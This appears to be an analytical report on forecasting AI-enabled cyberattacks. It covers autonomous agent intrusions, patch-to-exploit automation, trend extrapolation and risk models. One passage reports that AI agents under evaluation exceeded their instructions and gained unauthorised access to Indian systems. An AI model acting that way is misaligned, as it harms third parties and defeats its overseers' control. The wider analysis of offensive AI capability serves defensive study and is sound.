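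Suppose a project receives 20 valid reports of security flaws a month and can fix 25, so it has no backlog. If AI raises the number of reports to 60 a month, the backlog grows by 35 a month and reaches 210 after six months. Even if the reports then stopped, the project would need more than eight months to catch up.

AI may ease this bottleneck as well. Lbath and colleagues reported that by October 2025, agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. But researchers have tested AI less on fixing flaws than on finding them, and a maintainer who doesn't trust an AI-written fix still has to review it.

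A backlog of unfixed flaws was less dangerous when few people could find the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite one estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, there is about a 1.4% chance that someone else finds a given flaw during the 90 days that finders commonly allow for a fix. That estimate predates the current models. Thousands of people can now point similar models at the same code, so the rate is probably higher, and each month a flaw stays in the backlog carries more risk.

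### Less time between patch and attack

Publishing a fix can help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before it sends them to users. The researchers gave the model only what was public when each new version came out. It produced a working attack on all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, and the fastest took 12 hours.

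Users who installed every update immediately would still have been exposed, because the fixes had not yet reached them. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them sooner.

The researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, so a first attack would cost far more than $1,000. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed despite about $100,000 of computing.

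Data on real flaws are less clear. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) discusses the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard of how soon exploits appear, which shows the typical time shrinking towards zero over several years. But Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, even though the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026.

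The two sources may disagree partly because they measure different things. An exploit can exist before anyone uses it in an attack. The dashboard's sources have also changed over time. *Certifying Ghosts* accepts that the decline is real but says the data don't prove AI caused it. The best reading is that AI has made fast exploitation cheap in experiments and in some real campaigns, but hasn't yet clearly changed the average speed of exploitation.

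A shorter gap between a patch's release and the first attacks harms organisations that are slow to install patches the most. In the invented example below, attacks on a flaw used to begin 30 days after the patch and now begin after one day. Once attacks begin, an unpatched organisation has a 2% chance of a break-in each day.

| Installs the patch after | Days exposed, before | Days exposed, now | Chance of a break-in, before | Chance of a break-in, now |
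|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0 | 1 | 0% | 2% |
| 14 days | 0 | 13 | 0% | 23% |
| 60 days | 30 | 59 | 45% | 70% |

The change barely affects the fast organisation. The slowest gains the most extra days of exposure and ends up at the greatest risk. The organisation that patches after two weeks goes from safe to nearly a one-in-four chance of a break-in.

Many organisations patch slowly for understandable reasons, such as having to check that a patch won't stop a hospital system or a factory from working. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which software patches could take more than six months to reach 90% of employees' machines. When Microsoft fixes 1,400 flaws in a month, its customers have more updates to test and install, and those already behind can fall further behind.

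### The case that ordinary defences are enough

Other specialists think that organisations can stop most AI-run attacks with measures they should already have in place, such as installing updates promptly, using strong login checks and limiting what each account can do. The best evidence comes from the NCSC, which told CyberScoop's readers in November that recent AI-assisted attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel. It said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

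The NCSC sees attacks on many kinds of organisation and has no product to sell, so its judgement is worth taking seriously. But it can judge only the attacks it knows about, and may miss the stealthiest. Its finding also concerns what good practice would have prevented, and many victims didn't follow it. A week later, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

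Research on particular defences supports the same conclusion. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed measures by the evidence behind them. Established methods of designing secure software scored highest, and defences built on language models had the least evidence. The grades show which measures are safest to rely on today, but they don't show that AI defences are worse, because older methods have had longer to accumulate evidence.

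October's PHP exploits are a practical example, since the memory protection that stopped even the functioning ones was already in place on ordinary servers.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) bases a broader argument on the lack of a disaster. Lambert, who writes about open-weight models, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. Lambert saw little public evidence of great harm more than a month after GLM-5.3, which had reached a similar level, became available for anyone to download. A new exploit is also only one step towards harm. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious page and then profit from what the attack stole.

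But a month is short, and some intrusions stay hidden for longer. Lambert returned to the argument after a rush of serious flaws in late October, including those in PHP. He still largely agreed with it, but said he was nervous and that "fine" understated the expensive period of turbulence he now expected. His argument is strongest against predictions that a single open-weight release would cause sudden collapse. It is a much weaker reason to expect no rise in damage, and he doesn't claim there will be none.

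Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, tests good practice more directly because it has many of the controls that security specialists recommend. Those controls stopped Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had got past basic ones such as real-time antivirus on easier ranges. They didn't stop the closed Astra models, but nobody was responding to alerts on the network. Organisations with such controls still have some months to make sure someone responds to alerts before attackers can download a model as capable as the Astras.

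## How earlier forecasts turned out

Several published forecasts about AI and cyberattacks are now old enough to check. They have tended to underestimate how quickly agents' abilities would improve. Forecasts of real attacks seem more accurate so far, though some are worded so loosely that people can reasonably disagree about whether they came true.

### What the NCSC expected by 2027

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, contains the forecast most relevant to supervision. The agency rated the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" as "unlikely to 2027" and added, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop."

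British intelligence analysts use words such as "unlikely" for set ranges of probability, in this case about 25% to 35%. If the NCSC made ten well-judged forecasts at that level, about three of the events would still happen, so a single fully automated attack wouldn't show that the agency had misjudged the odds. The sentence about skilled people is a bolder claim because it gives no probability and allows no exceptions.

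Exploit_agent, the system that turned patches into attacks without human involvement, is the closest thing yet to a counterexample. Whether it is one depends mainly on the meaning of "advanced", a term the NCSC didn't define.

The system can reasonably be called advanced. Working out a flaw from its patch and then writing an exploit for it used to take a specialist. The NCSC expected AI to affect cybersecurity most by helping to find and exploit flaws. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that this was the first attacker Google had identified using language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and break in with it.

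However, the system attacked flaws that vendors had already fixed, and Riley reports that it turned up on an exposed server alongside victims' data. A careful intelligence service would be unlikely to leave them exposed. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states kept an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations. Vanderlee's description also covers events only up to the break-in.

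The NCSC's usage favours the narrower reading of "advanced". It expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the most out of AI in advanced operations. It separately forecast, as almost certain, that AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and so increase attacks on unpatched systems. Exploit_agent fits that second forecast very well, so it supports the NCSC's forecasts more than it undermines them.

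Other parts of the wording are ambiguous too. "To 2027" could mean until the year begins or ends. "Development" might not require a real attack. If it covers building a system that could carry one out, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve takeovers of AISI's Zero Energy network come close to fulfilling the forecast, although nobody was defending that network.

The claim that skilled people must stay involved has held up less well, at least if it applies to intrusions in general. Some ShinyHunters affiliates let agents do nearly all the work on systems the affiliates didn't understand. If the claim applies only to advanced attacks, as the sentence before it in the original suggests, the published cases don't include a clear counterexample.

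The table sets these two forecasts beside others from the same assessment.

| NCSC forecast, May 2025 | Stated likelihood | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes intrusions more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certain (95% or more) | Probably right: the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 |
| The time from disclosure of a flaw to exploitation, already down to days, gets shorter | Almost certain | Right in some campaigns, unclear on average |
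| Attackers mostly improve existing methods | Highly likely (80% to 90%) | Right, by the NCSC's own account of recent attacks |
| AI tools give more groups the ability to break in | Highly likely | Right: even a lone activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely (25% to 35%) | Not yet, on the narrower reading |
| Skilled people have to stay in the loop | None given | Wrong for some intrusions, unclear for advanced ones |

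The NCSC did well on the forecasts it was most confident about, but few people in 2025 would have disagreed with them. The evidence for two of the outcomes also comes from the agency's own later statements. The agency deserves some credit for warning that "technical surprise is likely", though the warning makes its forecast harder to fault.

The NCSC did well on a similar question in January 2024, when it wrote that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". In September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work.

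### Descriptions that went out of date

The *International AI Safety Report* mostly describes the present, but anyone planning a year or two ahead has to treat such descriptions as a rough forecast. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024), found that models appeared unable to carry out multi-step security tasks that need longer planning.

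In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that AI systems had found and exploited flaws in real open-source software by themselves, but that published systems had not yet carried out real intrusions autonomously. It also cited research in which unaided models solved no competition problem that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes.

An update that October, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), still found that AI systems had significant weaknesses in carrying out full attacks without human guidance. It concluded that people and AI working together were the main near-term threat. A month later, Anthropic reported the GTG-1002 campaign, which closely fitted that description.

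The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, stated that nobody had reported an end-to-end attack by an AI system in the real world, and attributed this to the systems' unreliability over long attacks. That explanation was out of date two months later, when AISI reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones. The statement about real attacks held until at least November, when Google published its case, and it still holds if that case is read as covering only the break-in.

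Both statements fairly summarized the evidence at the time but became misleading as agents improved. At AISI's recent doubling time of 4.7 months, time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.8 in nine months (2^(9/4.7)). So by November, the February description applied to agents that could handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the newest agents could.

A statement that something hasn't happened also doesn't indicate how close it is. The January 2025 and February 2026 editions both include a statement that autonomous attacks hadn't happened in the real world, although agents had improved greatly in between. A reader who treated the two statements as a trend would have expected the same one in the next edition.

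### An early forecast of benchmark scores

Numerical forecasts are much easier to check. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) predicted agents' future scores on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems. Lin and colleagues later tested GPT-5 on the same set.

They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a Cybench score. Together, the two steps give a predicted score for any month m:

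S(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × m)))

In this formula, a sets the starting score and b sets how fast the score rises. Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on past results for 38 models on six general benchmarks. Its typical error was about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a prediction from release dates alone. Some of these trials covered only two months, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work over a year.

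The researchers made one forecast for a simple scaffold, which allowed at most 50 messages and two million tokens per problem, and another based on the best published results.

| Forecast from February 2025 | Cybench score in January 2026 | Date of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 55% | June 2027 |
| Best published set-ups | 66% | December 2026 (95% interval: April 2026 to April 2029) |

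Both forecasts implied rapid progress. The *International AI Safety Report* gives scores of 10% for Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and 17.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024).

As a first check, Lin and colleagues measured GPT-5, from August 2025, at 45.9% with one scaffold and 48.6% with another. The published points imply roughly 49% for that month on the higher curve and 40% on the lower one. The higher curve rises from 66% in January to 90% 11 months later, which requires b to be about 0.14, and extending it back five months from January gives the 49%. Both GPT-5 results fall between the two estimates, so the forecast was about right for mid-2025 unless another model was already doing much better.

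By January 2026 the forecast was probably too low. On OpenAI's own capture-the-flag problems, the success rate rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with a model released three months later. This is about an 8.6-fold increase in the odds of success, and the same increase in odds would have raised GPT-5's score on Cybench from 48.6% to about 89%.

This is a rough estimate, because a model's performance can vary greatly between two sets of such problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Even so, Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast, which they fitted almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models, might be too conservative.

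### Extrapolating AISI's trend

AISI warns that the curve it fits to time horizons is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. But people often extend such curves, so it is worth checking where this one would have led. With a doubling time of d months, the time needed to go from a horizon of H₀ to a longer one, T, is:

m = d × log₂(T / H₀)

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, which is 4.9 doublings. That would take 39 months, until December 2028, at AISI's older rate of eight months per doubling, or 23 months, until August 2027, at the newer rate of 4.7 months.

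But by May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's tasks that take people eight hours or more, on every attempt and under the usual token cap. Taken at face value, 4.9 doublings in eight months works out to one doubling about every seven weeks.

That figure probably exaggerates the acceleration. AISI estimates a horizon from results across its whole suite, so success on six tasks isn't enough to establish one. Those six may happen to suit AI, and AISI has few human completion times for them, so some may take people less than eight hours.

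The starting point may also be too low, because the trend describes the best models and AISI gives Sonnet 4.5's horizon only as an example. The table shows how much a higher starting point would have changed the date predicted for an eight-hour horizon.

| Assumed best 80% horizon in September 2025 | Date at 8 months per doubling | Date at 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | December 2028 | August 2027 |
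| 32 minutes | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| 64 minutes | August 2027 | November 2026 |

The choice of starting model could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even a starting horizon four times as long as Sonnet 4.5's would have put the date six months too late. For the faster trend to reach eight hours by May 2026, the best model of September 2025 would have needed a horizon of about two and a half hours.

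A forecaster in 2025 would have done worse than the faster trend suggests, because AISI's estimate was still eight months that November. AISI lowered it to 4.7 months in February 2026, only three months before publishing the Mythos Preview result. That change made the predicted date 16 months earlier.

AISI's February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Starting from 16 minutes, those rates give a wait of 20 to 25 months. That range is far too narrow for a forecast because it doesn't account for the chance that the next model will break the trend.

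A trend fitted to many models changes slowly, even after a jump in capability. AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview to METR's results on software tasks shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

### Where the errors came from

The Cybench forecast and the extrapolation from AISI's figures were both wrong because they assumed that new models would improve at the pace of earlier ones, and the new models improved faster. Both predictions were precise enough for anyone to see that they were wrong and estimate by how much.

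Many forecasts of attacks are worded so loosely that it is difficult to judge whether they came true. In November 2025, Google Cloud predicted that attackers would fully embrace AI in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud report warns of AI-driven cyberattacks and global extortion surge* (2025). The prediction came true if using AI to translate messages counts as fully embracing it. It mostly didn't if attackers have to let AI run their intrusions, since only 6.5% of the accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude to move through a victim's network. The NCSC worded its forecast more carefully, but "advanced" is also open to interpretation.

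Forecasts of AI ability did worse than forecasts of attacks, at least where the error can be measured. The extrapolation from Sonnet 4.5 was 15 months late at the faster rate and 31 months late at the slower one. Forecasts of attacks were mostly that people would stay involved, and mostly they have. But predicting little change is usually safe over a year or two, so this record is less impressive than it looks.

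The *International AI Safety Report 2026* was also right that people would stay involved in attacks, but partly for a reason that no longer holds. It said people were still involved because agents failed in long attacks. Agents can now complete long attacks on networks that nobody watches, yet operators still choose most of the targets and handle the money. Doubts about how agents would perform on defended networks may explain some of this, and so may the difficulty of turning stolen data into income. The forecast will keep holding only as long as reasons like these do, and better scores on undefended networks won't show when those reasons no longer apply.

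## How to turn capability trends into forecasts of attacks

Knowing how fast AI agents are improving isn't enough to forecast attacks. When the agents' time horizon doubles, the number of successful attacks might rise by a tenth or fivefold. The increase depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how many of their targets have a weakness to exploit.

### Why twice the task length doesn't mean twice the attacks

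A forecaster can split the harm from one kind of attack into four factors:

Harm per year = N × A × p × D

The harm from attacks in a year can be estimated as N × A × p × D, where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average harm from a success. As a hypothetical example, if 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year and 4% of the attempts succeed, there are 400 successful attacks. If each does $200,000 of harm, the total is $80 million.

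Companies already estimate their own cyber risk in a similar way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a leading method called FAIR, which breaks risk into measurable factors and expresses the total in money. The paper also lists scarce data and rapid change as major problems in estimating cyber risk.

A longer time horizon most directly raises p. In METR's formula, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by eˢ, where s is the slope of the curve. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling raises the odds by 82%, but the number of successes rises by less than that.

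| Chance of success now | After the horizon doubles | Increase in successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 75% |
| 50% | 65% | 29% |
| 80% | 88% | 10% |
| 95% | 97% | 2% |

With a steeper slope, one doubling could more than double agents' successes on tasks they nearly always fail. Their success rate can rise only a little on tasks they usually complete.

Many attempts also fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Suppose only 5% of targets have a weakness that attackers can find, and attackers get into 80% of those, which gives the 4% success rate in the example. Doubling the horizon raises the 80% to 88%, so the 400 successful attacks become 440. Even a perfect agent would manage only 500, unless it found weaknesses that earlier attackers had missed.

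But the same doubling could also lead operators to stop supervising, which would free enough of their time for ten times as many attempts. If each group made 500 attempts and succeeded half as often as before, there would be 2,000 successful attacks, five times the original number.

### Which trend changes which factor

| Trend | Factor it changes most | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time horizons | Chance of success | Little effect on targets with no weakness to exploit |
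| Less supervision | Attempts per attacker | Unattended agents may fail more often |
| Open-weight models and ready-made tools | Number of attackers | Newcomers may be less skilled and pick smaller victims |
| Faster exploits for patched flaws | Chance of success | Mostly affects organisations that patch slowly |
| Active defence and faster fixes | Chance of success, downwards | Attackers may move to weaker targets |
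| Automated payment fraud | Harm per success | Depends on how soon the victim notices |

AI-assisted attackers have already committed payment fraud in India. According to *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026), they altered business records and approvals so that legitimate systems paid out money without raising an alert. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, found that AI agents had cut the time between break-in and final damage from days to a few hours. CERT-In didn't say how much money was lost.

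This kind of theft could weaken one limit on the number of attacks, which is that a ransomware gang needs people to negotiate with each victim. A fraudulent payment brings in money without negotiation, though someone still has to launder it.

The factors also affect one another. Suppose 100 skilled attackers each make ten attempts a year and succeed 30% of the time, which gives 300 successful attacks. New tools then attract 900 beginners, who each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and do a tenth as much harm per success. Attempts rise 46-fold, from 1,000 to 46,000, but successes rise only 2.5-fold, to 750, and total harm rises by 15%.

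A forecaster who raised the number of attackers and attempts but left the other two factors unchanged would expect 46 times as much harm. Estimating each kind of attacker separately is therefore safer. The attributes Zhang proposes for describing attackers, such as their money and available time, are a reasonable basis for this.

### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a research non-profit, has published detailed risk models of this kind. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios. The scenarios range from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to espionage by one of the most capable states, and include ransomware and infrastructure sabotage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes this work as one of a small number of publications the field is building on.

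For each scenario, the researchers began with a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They estimated the four factors from past incidents, police and industry data, and a specialist's review. They then split the chance of success into steps, using MITRE's list of attacker goals:

p = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Each term is the chance of completing a step, given that the previous step succeeded. If any step fails, the whole attack fails.

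Next, they estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability. They measured ability by the hardest task the system could complete in either Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag problems, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. An expert might estimate, for example, how often ransomware groups would break into a small company if their AI could solve a particular BountyBench task. The expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range.

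Human experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

Finally, a simulation estimated the total. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a range of possible totals. Because each run used only one expert, the effects compound in the total when that expert is pessimistic about several factors.

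Murray and colleagues ran the models for two levels of AI ability. With the best AI of October 2025, which completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. For an AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks, the estimates were significantly higher than for the October 2025 AI.

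No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure. The ShinyHunters thefts of 2026 give reason to doubt that result because they show that attempts per attacker can rise steeply, although one group can't establish an average.

The inputs are the weakest part of the work. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates. The risk estimates for the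 eight scenarios that only simulated experts assessed may therefore be too low.

The human experts' estimates had problems too. One expert gave an estimate a third of the no-AI figure, apparently because they overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult.

In the espionage scenario and the one on ransomware against large companies, harm fell when attackers gained AI. The simulated experts thought that the tools of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers, which is possible. But part of the fall came from how the simulation handles ranges. For quantities, it uses this average:

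Mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the best guess without AI is ten attempts a year, with a range from two to 60 and a mean of 17. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 but gives a range of only eight to 16, the mean falls to 12. The model would then forecast fewer attempts even though the expert expected more. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

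The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt, both of which push the estimates up. But the models can underestimate types of attack that nobody has yet carried out, because the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero.

The risk models also don't predict when harm will reach a given level. For that, a forecaster needs a separate prediction of benchmark scores, and such predictions have recently been too low. The risk models give the same risk for all AI systems that can complete every task, however much those systems differ.

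Murray and colleagues say their results aren't a forecast and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. For now, the structure of their estimate is more useful than the totals, because someone who disagrees can replace the particular factor they dispute.

Zhang cites broader, early polling of experts from 2025, which suggested a growing consensus that AI may favour attackers over defenders, at least in the short term. This is a reason to expect p to rise, but it doesn't show by how much.

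### What the attack data of 2026 show

Several counts rose sharply in 2026, but they measure different things.

| Count | Earlier | Later | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed (Google) | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 | Defenders searching harder |
| Flaws exploited (Google) | 10.5 a month in 2025 | 18 a month, January to August 2026 | More known flaws to choose from, better detection |
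| Zero-days exploited (Google) | 8 a month in 2025 | 11 a month, January to August 2026 | Better detection, several flaws used in one campaign |
| Breach reports in Japan | About 105 a month, April 2025 to March 2026 | 830 in 16 days of October 2026 | Breaches at shared suppliers, more reporting |

The number of disclosed flaws is the worst guide to attacks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years* (2026) reports that two versions of Chrome released in June contained 1,072 security fixes, compared with 1,036 in the previous 23 versions. Google's AI tools helped find the flaws. If the count jumps because defenders are fixing their software faster, attacks could even fall afterwards.

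Counts of exploited flaws are closer to what forecasters want to know. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's averages for all exploited flaws and for zero-days. If the total includes zero-days, as seems likely, subtracting them leaves two or three n-days (flaws that vendors had already disclosed or patched) a month in 2025 and about seven a month in 2026. N-day exploitation therefore nearly tripled, while zero-day exploitation rose by little more than a third.

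This pattern fits the idea that AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026) reports that Google attributed the increase to rapid exploitation of high-risk flaws rather than to "a flood of new zero-days". But Google described the use of AI to analyse patches only as a possible reason.

August's 22 zero-days are more striking, but a single month is too little evidence of a new trend. Otto compares them with an average of 11 a month earlier in the year, but Woollacott's figures show that this average includes August. Without August, it was about nine, barely above 2025's eight. If zero-days appeared independently at that rate, fewer than one month in a thousand would have 22 or more. But they don't appear independently, because one group may use several in the same campaign, so such months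 should be more common than that.

Google's counts can also change later. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns in its review of 2025 that investigators keep discovering past incidents and that its data may not cover all zero-day exploitation. Counts for recent months are the most likely to grow, since investigators have had the least time to examine incidents from those months.

Counts from different organisations are hard to combine. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws recorded in 2026, a share that has stayed steady. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, about 0.2% of the 67,000 flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had counted by September. The periods differ slightly, but most of the sevenfold gap must come from what each organisation counts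 as exploitation.

Even with the exploited share steady at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws more than doubled, because more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. That also exceeded a forecast Greig reported in September, in which experts expected about 96,000 new flaws by the end of the year.

Even a count of exploited flaws doesn't give the number of attacks, because several groups can exploit the same flaw, each against any number of victims. In February 2026, at least six groups exploited one flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which sells remote-access products. The first did so within four days of the flaw's disclosure, and five more had followed within a week.

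Breach reports are the closest thing to a count of successful attacks. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 2,094 cases of unauthorised access between 1 April and 16 October. Businesses reported 303 of them in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, which leaves an average of 192 a month from April to August. The daily rate in October was about five times September's.

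Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of these attacks to AI tools. However, Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) reports a surge in breaches through suppliers such as email distribution platforms. One break-in at a supplier with 50 clients may lead to 50 reports.

A simple formula separates these effects:

Reports = successful attacks × share that victims detect and report × reports per attack

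Suppose, for illustration, that publicity made victims 1.5 times as likely to detect and report a breach in October, and that supplier breaches doubled the number of reports per attack. Together these would triple reports even if attacks had not increased. The fivefold rise in reports would then mean that attacks had risen by about 70%, and AI might have caused all or only part of that increase.

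The Japanese figures also show that the number of attacks is only loosely related to harm. Six of the 2,094 incidents (0.3%) each exposed the data of more than ten million people. Together, they account for at least 60 million of the 260 million people affected, a total that counts many people more than once. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies, so they would miss attacks like those on Indian banks.

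Government warnings can support such counts but can't replace them. The Hacker News reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It says some took internet-facing services offline and others gave attackers a foothold for more work by agents. The attackers used weaknesses such as passwords left in published code and systems that didn't require a login.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The two agencies see different victims, so their agreement on timing makes a real increase in the autumn very likely. The size of the increase is unclear, because a "marked rise" could mean 30% or 300%.

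### An illustrative forecast for one year

The table continues the example of 200 criminal groups and shows how their attacks might change over a year. All the values are invented to illustrate the method.

| Factor | Start | Low | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 200 | 240 | 500 | New tools attract few or many newcomers |
| Attempts per group | 50 | 75 | 300 | Most operators keep supervising, or many stop |
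| Chance of success | 4% | 3.2% | 5% | Agents are noisy, or they get into every vulnerable target |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 | Smaller victims, or more payment fraud |
| **Successful attacks** | **400** | **576** | **7,500** | |
| **Total harm** | **$80 million** | **$69 million** | **$1.8 billion** | |

In the low case, successful attacks rise by 44% but total harm falls because attackers hit smaller victims, so forecasts of "more attacks" and "less damage" would both be right.

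The range for total harm is probably too wide. Suppose each factor has a 10% chance of ending up below its low value and a 10% chance of ending up above its high value. If the factors vary independently, the chance that all four fall below their low values is only one in 10,000. A better method measures the uncertainty in each factor on a logarithmic scale and combines the squares:

w = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²), where each wᵢ = ½ × ln(high / low)

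This assumes that each factor follows a bell curve on that scale. The combined w is 0.89, and e⁰·⁸⁹ is about 2.4. The middle estimate, using the midpoint of each range on the logarithmic scale, is $353 million. Dividing and multiplying it by 2.4 gives an 80% range of roughly $145 million to $860 million.

The factors probably aren't independent, however. A strong new open-weight model could increase the number of groups, their attempts and their success rate at once. If all four factors moved together perfectly, the 80% range would be the table's full span, from $69 million to $1.8 billion. If extra attempts came mainly from error-prone unattended agents, a lower success rate would partly offset the rise in attempts, and the range would be narrower than if the factors were independent.

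Better information about attempts per group would help most, because they contribute 61% of the combined uncertainty (their share of w²). Knowing the number of attempts exactly would cut the 80% range from a sixfold spread to a threefold one. With these values, learning how many operators have stopped supervising would improve the forecast more than learning the exact chance of success, which is mainly what a new measurement of time horizons would help estimate. A forecaster with different ranges could use the same method and might reach a different conclusion.

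### How to word a question about autonomous attacks

"Will there be an autonomous AI cyberattack by the end of 2027?" is a poor forecasting question because two forecasters could agree on every fact about exploit_agent and still disagree about whether it already makes the answer yes.

| Vague part | Problem | More precise version |
|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous" | May mean able, unsupervised or merely fast | Nobody approved, corrected or redirected the agent between launch and result |
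| "AI" | Might include a fixed script that a model wrote | A language-model agent chose the steps during the attack |
| "Cyberattack" | Might end at the break-in | The agent got in, moved to another machine, and copied data or disrupted a service |
| "There will be" | Nobody may ever publish the evidence | A named organisation describes the attack in a public report by a set date |

The question should also exclude intrusions that occur during tests. CERT-In disclosed that AI agents under evaluation had exceeded their instructions and gained unauthorised access to Indian systems. These were real intrusions, but nobody had chosen to attack India, so they provide little evidence of how criminals or spies delegate to AI.

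A better version would be: "Will Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, the NCSC or CISA publish a report by 31 March 2028 of an intrusion during 2027 that an attacker's language-model agent carried out with no human intervention after launch?" The agent would have to gain access to an organisation that had not agreed to a test, move to at least one other machine, and copy data or disrupt a service. Intervention would mean approving, correcting or redirecting the agent. The answer would be no unless the report stated explicitly that nobody intervened.

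Testing the wording on past cases helps find gaps. GTG-1002's campaign wouldn't count, because its operators approved the critical steps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a test. The published evidence isn't enough to count Exploit_agent, since news accounts don't establish who or what acted after the break-in. The ShinyHunters thefts come close, but Anthropic described the human input as minimal, which still allows for some.

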